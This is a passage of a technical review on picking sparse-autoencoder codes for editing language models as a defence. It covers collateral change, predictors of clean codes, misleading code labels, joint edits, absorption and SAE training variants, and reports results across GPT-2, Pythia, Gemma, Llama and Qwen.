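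In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the gradient is a filter and d is a pattern. The overlap between two decoder vectors is easy for a defender to compute, but it compares two patterns, while collateral change depends on a filter and a pattern. Suppose two codes have the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. If a later code has the sensitivity (0.6, 0.8), raising the first code by 1 moves the later code by 0.6. A later code with the sensitivity (0, 1.25) responds just as strongly to the second code but ignores the first. The same decoder overlap can therefore come with different amounts of collateral change. Overlap should still be a warning sign when there are more codes than dimensions, because the later codes can't each respond to a different earlier code and ignore all the others.

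The formula also shows a weakness in the collateral score. For example, an edit of strength 1 might move three later codes by 0.9, 0.04 and 0.03.

| Strength | Changes in the later codes | Number above 0.05 | Change in logits | Collateral per effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.04, 0.03 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8, 0.08, 0.06 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.6, 0.16, 0.12 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

How clean a code looks depends on how strongly it is pushed. When Duan doubled the strength from 0.5 to 1 in GPT-2, the score for the codes expected to be cleanest rose from 0.76 to 1.71. A score measured at one strength may therefore not hold at the strength a defence needs.

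### The best predictor changes from model to model

Duan computed about two dozen statistics for each code without editing anything. One, decoder crowding, is the average overlap between a code's decoder vector and its nearest neighbours. Another, the direct-logit footprint, is the size of the change the decoder vector would make to the logits if it skipped the remaining layers. Others describe how often and how strongly the code is active, and which codes are active alongside it. Duan then fitted a linear regression on four-fifths of the codes and used it to predict the scores of the rest.

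The next table gives rank correlations. The combined prediction leaves out how strongly the code is normally active, and the last column uses only that strength.

| Model | Leading single predictor | Its correlation | Number of later codes changed, combined prediction | The same, from activation strength alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Crowding, for the number changed | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
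| Pythia-70M | Direct-logit footprint, for the number changed | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the encoder vector, for stability | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct-logit footprint, for the number changed | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Overlap between codes had the expected effect in GPT-2, where editing crowded codes disturbed more later codes. In Pythia, crowded codes had less stable effects (−0.36), but the geometry of the vectors hardly predicted how many later codes would change (0.09). Gemma gave the weakest results. The combined prediction was only slightly better than activation strength alone, and nothing predicted stability as defined above (0.03 for the combined prediction). The 0.35 in the table is for a stricter measure of stability that also penalises effects in opposite directions.

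Llama's high figure partly reflects the size of the edit, because its decoder vectors differ in length and adding a longer one has a larger effect on the model. The correlation with the change in logits was 0.73 for vector length and 0.67 for the footprint. Dividing by the size of the effect removes much of this influence and lowers the combined prediction from 0.63 to 0.47, which is still well above the 0.23 from activation strength.

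The SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia were also the most crowded, with average overlaps of 0.39 and 0.37, compared with 0.26 for Llama and 0.18 for Gemma. Crowding may predict collateral change only in heavily crowded SAEs, but four models are too few to establish that, and they also differ in size and SAE design.

### Choosing codes that nobody has edited yet

To test whether the correlation could help a defender pick good codes, Duan trained the predictor on some codes, used it to rank the others, and edited the 25 to 32 codes at each end of the ranking in new passages.

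| Model | Stability, predicted clean / messy | Collateral per effect, predicted clean / messy | Reliable difference in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 | Collateral |

The result for Llama is the most useful for a defence. Its predicted-clean codes caused 26 per cent less collateral change per unit of effect than its predicted-messy codes, and both groups changed the logits by the same amount. In Gemma the reduction was only 4 per cent, and the predicted-clean codes also had slightly larger effects, which lowers the ratio. GPT-2's collateral result is borderline because it fails the stricter of two corrections for multiple testing. In Pythia, the predicted-clean codes disturbed more later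 codes than the predicted-messy ones (25.9 compared with 23.3), and their collateral change per unit of effect was slightly lower only because their effect was larger.

The screen was also sensitive to the SAE. With a Llama SAE four times as wide, the statistics still predicted the scores of unseen codes, but the difference in collateral change between the two groups was no longer reliable (0.248 compared with 0.293, p = 0.09). A defender can't reuse a rule such as "avoid crowded codes" in a different SAE, and has to edit a few hundred codes in each one to fit a new predictor. At 48 passages per code, editing 300 codes takes 14,400 runs, whereas testing all 2.1 million codes in the SAE used to find GPT-4o's toxic persona would take about 100 million.

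Even the best codes in the larger models had a stability of only about 0.2, so most of the edit's effect on the output in any one passage differed from the edit's average effect.

### A label can fail when the code is edited

None of these scores measures whether an edit has the effect that the code's label implies. People usually label a code by reading the texts that activate it most, then confirm the label with one edit at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this is not enough, and vary the strength of the edit and the number of codes edited together.

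Their clearest case is code 3997 in an SAE for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Judging by the texts that activate it, the code represents the model's disclaimers about being an AI, along with comparisons to humans. Without an edit, 97 per cent of answers to three introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. Lowering the code by 200 reduced this to 61 per cent, as the label suggests. It also raised the share of answers written as a collective "we" from 6 to 100 per cent, which a defender relying on the label would not have expected. The text remained fluent, with nearly the same variety of words.

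In Qwen3-1.7B, raising a code with a similar label by 500 cut disclaimers from 88 to 34 per cent, although the label implies an increase, and the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. But most of those answers were full of repeated phrases, and only 12 of 96 were intact. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen codes found no other coherent second behaviour, partly because the text usually broke down before the behaviour changed. The evidence for coherent switches therefore comes mainly from one Gemma code, with 36 answers at each strength. That is enough to show that a label can be misleading, but not to estimate how often.

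Common coherence checks can also miss this kind of damage. A standard detector, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, flagged none of the 96 damaged Qwen answers, although their variety of words was less than half the normal level. A defender who raises the strength until such a detector flags the answers will set it too high.

### Editing several codes together

When a factor is split across several codes, a defender has to edit them all at once, which can do much more damage than single edits suggest. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three Qwen codes for philosophical language, with decoder vectors nearly at right angles. Suppressing any one of them by 500 left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but contained meaningless placeholders. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400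 when they pushed the activations equally far in random directions.

Five other sets of three codes, matched for the size of the push, produced no placeholders in 360 answers. They caused more ordinary repetition and breakdown, so the first set stands out for the type of damage it causes. In Gemma, raising three codes together broke 58 per cent of answers to everyday prompts. Raising one of them by the same amount broke none, and a random push the same size as the combined one broke 1.7 per cent.

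The effects of several edits add up under the first-order formula, so three shifts that are harmless alone can together be large enough to matter. The comparison with random pushes shows that length alone doesn't explain the harm. A screen such as Duan's scores codes one at a time and can't detect this combined effect, so a defender should test the whole set of codes together.

### Codes that represent functions

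A good code can have an unstable effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* distinguishes codes tied to a fixed piece of information, such as a country, from codes that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Copying "apple" and copying "car" raise different logits, so a code that helps with copying can perform the same function every time and still have no consistent effect on the output.

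Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues removed one code at a time from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and recorded the change in the logits in up to 64 contexts where the code was active. They found 239 cases of codes that were active throughout four tasks, such as copying, applying made-up rules and translating. Only three had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Yet removing nine of these codes together cut the model's accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent on a task where it had to find a trigger word and give its label. Removing nine equally active codes instead left accuracy at 94 per cent on average.

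The codes they selected with RAVEL as linked to a city's country had more structured effects, but a single consistent direction was still rare. In the SAE with the most such cases, 14 of the 1,167 codes with enough data had one. These figures may understate how orderly country codes are. For one SAE, the selection included 12,900 codes, a fifth of the total, and many of them probably have little to do with countries.

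Duan's stability score would be lower for every copying code. That is reasonable for a defence meant to suppress one fixed output, such as a phrase or a fact. If the aim is to disable an operation, such as following instructions hidden in a document, the defender should measure whether the operation fails and ignore the direction of the logits.

### Selecting codes by their effect

The obvious remedy for misleading labels is to choose codes by the effects of editing them. Arad and colleagues' output score does this, and filtering by it nearly doubled the AxBench score in one layer of Gemma. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, cited by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, write each code's description from its effect on the output and find that descriptions based on inputs miss the causal effect. Both approaches measure the target effect. A defender would still need to add a test on harmless prompts, since editing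 a code can make the right words much more likely and also do widespread damage.

Most steering methods select codes by how differently they behave on examples with and without the factor. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) shows that this ranking is a poor predictor of which codes steer well. Increasing the number of top-ranked codes from 100 to 1,500 didn't steadily improve steering. When the researchers kept the top 50 codes and drew another 50 at random from the next 100, some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

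They blame feature splitting. One piece of a split factor may rank high while another ranks low, even though editing either has a similar effect. Their method, NIFS, recovers the missing pieces in three steps:

1. Take a code from the top of the ranking.
2. Add the codes with the most similar decoder vectors, chosen from a somewhat longer list of top-ranked codes.
3. Continue until the set reaches its planned size, and weight each added neighbour by its similarity to the codes taken from the top.

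NIFS raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, which covered two models, three tasks and four ways of ranking codes. Half the gains were below about 1.2 percentage points. The largest was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic, where the success rate rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. The only check on collateral change was a fluency score, which barely changed. NIFS doesn't measure what a code does to the output, so it could be combined with an output score.

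These results complicate the use of overlap as a warning sign. Duan found that codes with close neighbours caused more collateral change in GPT-2, whereas Liu and colleagues deliberately pick close neighbours and get better steering. Both can be true, because an edit that also affects neighbouring codes adds to the target effect if they are parts of the same factor, but causes collateral change if they belong to another. The cosine between two decoder vectors does not distinguish these cases.

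Liu and colleagues also compared SAE edits with a difference in means. The best SAE method did better on five of the six combinations of model and task, including both toxicity tests. In Zhu and colleagues' safety tests, by contrast, the difference in means had roughly tied with the best SAE. Liu and colleagues' SAE edits combine many codes into one direction, so their results suggest that SAEs can help clean up a direction, but give little support for editing a single pure code.

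### Absorption, and nested dictionaries as a remedy

Selection can only choose among the codes that training has produced. The sparsity penalty itself causes absorption, in which a code for pigs partly replaces a code for mammals. Suppose the model represents "mammal" and "pig" as perpendicular unit vectors, and a text about a pig activates both. An SAE can use a separate code for each, or it can give the pig code a decoder vector that points halfway between the two and leave the mammal code off.

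| Arrangement | Codes active on a pig | Sum of the codes | Squared error, all codes | Squared error, mammal code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | Mammal 1, pig 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorption | Pig 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the activations perfectly, but absorption uses fewer codes and has a smaller sum, so ordinary SAE training favours it. Absorption causes problems for editing because suppressing the mammal code has no effect on pigs, and suppressing the pig code also removes the information that the animal is a mammal.

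The last column shows how Matryoshka SAEs discourage this. Their codes form nested groups, and training adds up the reconstruction error of every group:

loss = sum over groups of squared error( activations, reconstruction from that group alone )

Suppose the smallest group contains the mammal code but not the pig code. Absorption then raises that group's error on pigs from 1 to 2, so training penalises turning the mammal code off. This protection depends on the general code being in a smaller group than the specific one. That is likely, because common factors reduce a small group's error most.

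Karvonen and colleagues compared several SAE designs using real edits on RAVEL, and Matryoshka SAEs did best. Hoang and colleagues' removal experiments were less favourable. Among country codes with enough data, 30 per cent had effects with some simple structure in the Matryoshka SAE, compared with 36 per cent in an ordinary TopK SAE and 14 per cent in the oldest design, which uses a ReLU. On the made-up-rules task, removing 20 Matryoshka codes cut accuracy to 18 per cent, while removing 22 TopK codes cut it only to 47 per cent. On the other three tasks, the two designs were within about 7 points of each other.

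Much of the advantage over the older design may therefore come from TopK, which both SAEs use to limit the number of active codes. The tasks also don't pair a specific concept with a general one, such as pigs with mammals, so they don't test absorption directly. A direct test would suppress the code for a general concept and check whether the edit also affects specific cases of it.

### Penalising overlap and penalising weights

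A more direct approach is to penalise decoder vectors that point in similar directions:

loss = usual SAE loss + γ × sum over pairs of codes i ≠ j of cos( d_i, d_j )²

In the pig example, the absorbed code has a cosine of 0.71 with the mammal code, which adds 0.5 to the sum, while separate codes add nothing, so the penalty would discourage absorption. It would also push apart the pieces of a split factor and factors that the model actually represents along similar directions. The first-order formula doesn't guarantee that later layers would then respond less. Like the total correlation penalty in a VAE, the penalty targets a property that ought to accompany clean edits rather than the edits themselves.

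A simpler penalty gives some indirect evidence. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add the squared weights of the SAE to its loss:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × ( sum of squared encoder weights + sum of squared decoder weights )

Their decoder vectors have a fixed length, so in practice the penalty shrinks only the encoder. A code that contributes too little to the reconstruction shrinks to nothing. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-70M, about 90 per cent of the codes collapsed, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. The remaining codes were much more reproducible across seeds. About 35 per cent appeared in all three training runs, compared with less than 2 per cent without the penalty.

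Jedryszek and Crook tested editing by adding five times a code's decoder vector while the model generated text, with three prompts per code. A language model judged whether the text had moved towards the code's described meaning. Among codes with a valid description, the success rate was 6.3 per cent without the penalty and 13.0 per cent with it. All 300 sampled codes had a valid description without the penalty, but only 185 of 300 did with it. If codes without a description count as failures, the rate with the penalty is 8.0 per cent (72 out of 900), and the difference could easily be chance. The 13.0 per cent figure is still relevant because a defender who searches by description would never try the undescribed codes. Most edits failed by either measure, and the experiment didn't measure collateral change.

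The average overlap between surviving codes was almost the same with the penalty (0.042) as without it (0.043). Jedryszek and Crook conclude that the improvement comes from removing redundant codes, not from making the rest more perpendicular. But a few close neighbours barely change the average. If a code among 1,699 gained five neighbours with a cosine of 0.7, its average overlap would rise by only about 0.002. Duan's crowding statistic, which uses only the nearest neighbours, would show whether near-duplicates had disappeared.

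They also suspect, but didn't test, that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 codes would learn largely similar ones. Losing nine-tenths of the codes is a further risk for a defence, because a rare hazard contributes little to average reconstruction, so its code may be among those that collapse.

### Training on the model's output

An ordinary SAE treats an error in any direction of the activations as equally bad, although later layers are far more sensitive to some directions than to others. End-to-end training adds a term that compares the model's predictions before and after the SAE's copy replaces the activations. It is expensive because every training step has to run the language model. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) uses the extra term only for the last 25 million tokens:

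loss = 0.5 × ( squared error + a × KL( predictions with the copy, original predictions ) )

The factor a is the squared error divided by the KL term, recalculated for every batch so that the two parts always have equal weight. This short fine-tuning removed 20 to 50 per cent of the prediction loss caused by using the copy. It usually matched full end-to-end training and took about half as long.

The evidence on editing is mixed. Karvonen reports that RAVEL and sparse probing scores improved substantially for ReLU SAEs, while SCR fell. SCR and sparse probing are only proxies, and Chanin's audit gives little reason to trust the SCR result. RAVEL tests real edits, but SAEBench's version applies them to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so a more accurate reconstruction can raise the score even if the codes are no better separated.

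Another of Karvonen's experiments supports the same conclusion. A correction to the SAE restricted to two dimensions achieved more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning. A change this small is unlikely to have reorganised thousands of codes. The gain should matter most to a defence that passes the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers. If the defence adds back what the SAE failed to reconstruct, fine-tuning can help only by improving the edited code's decoder vector or the conditions under which that code activates.
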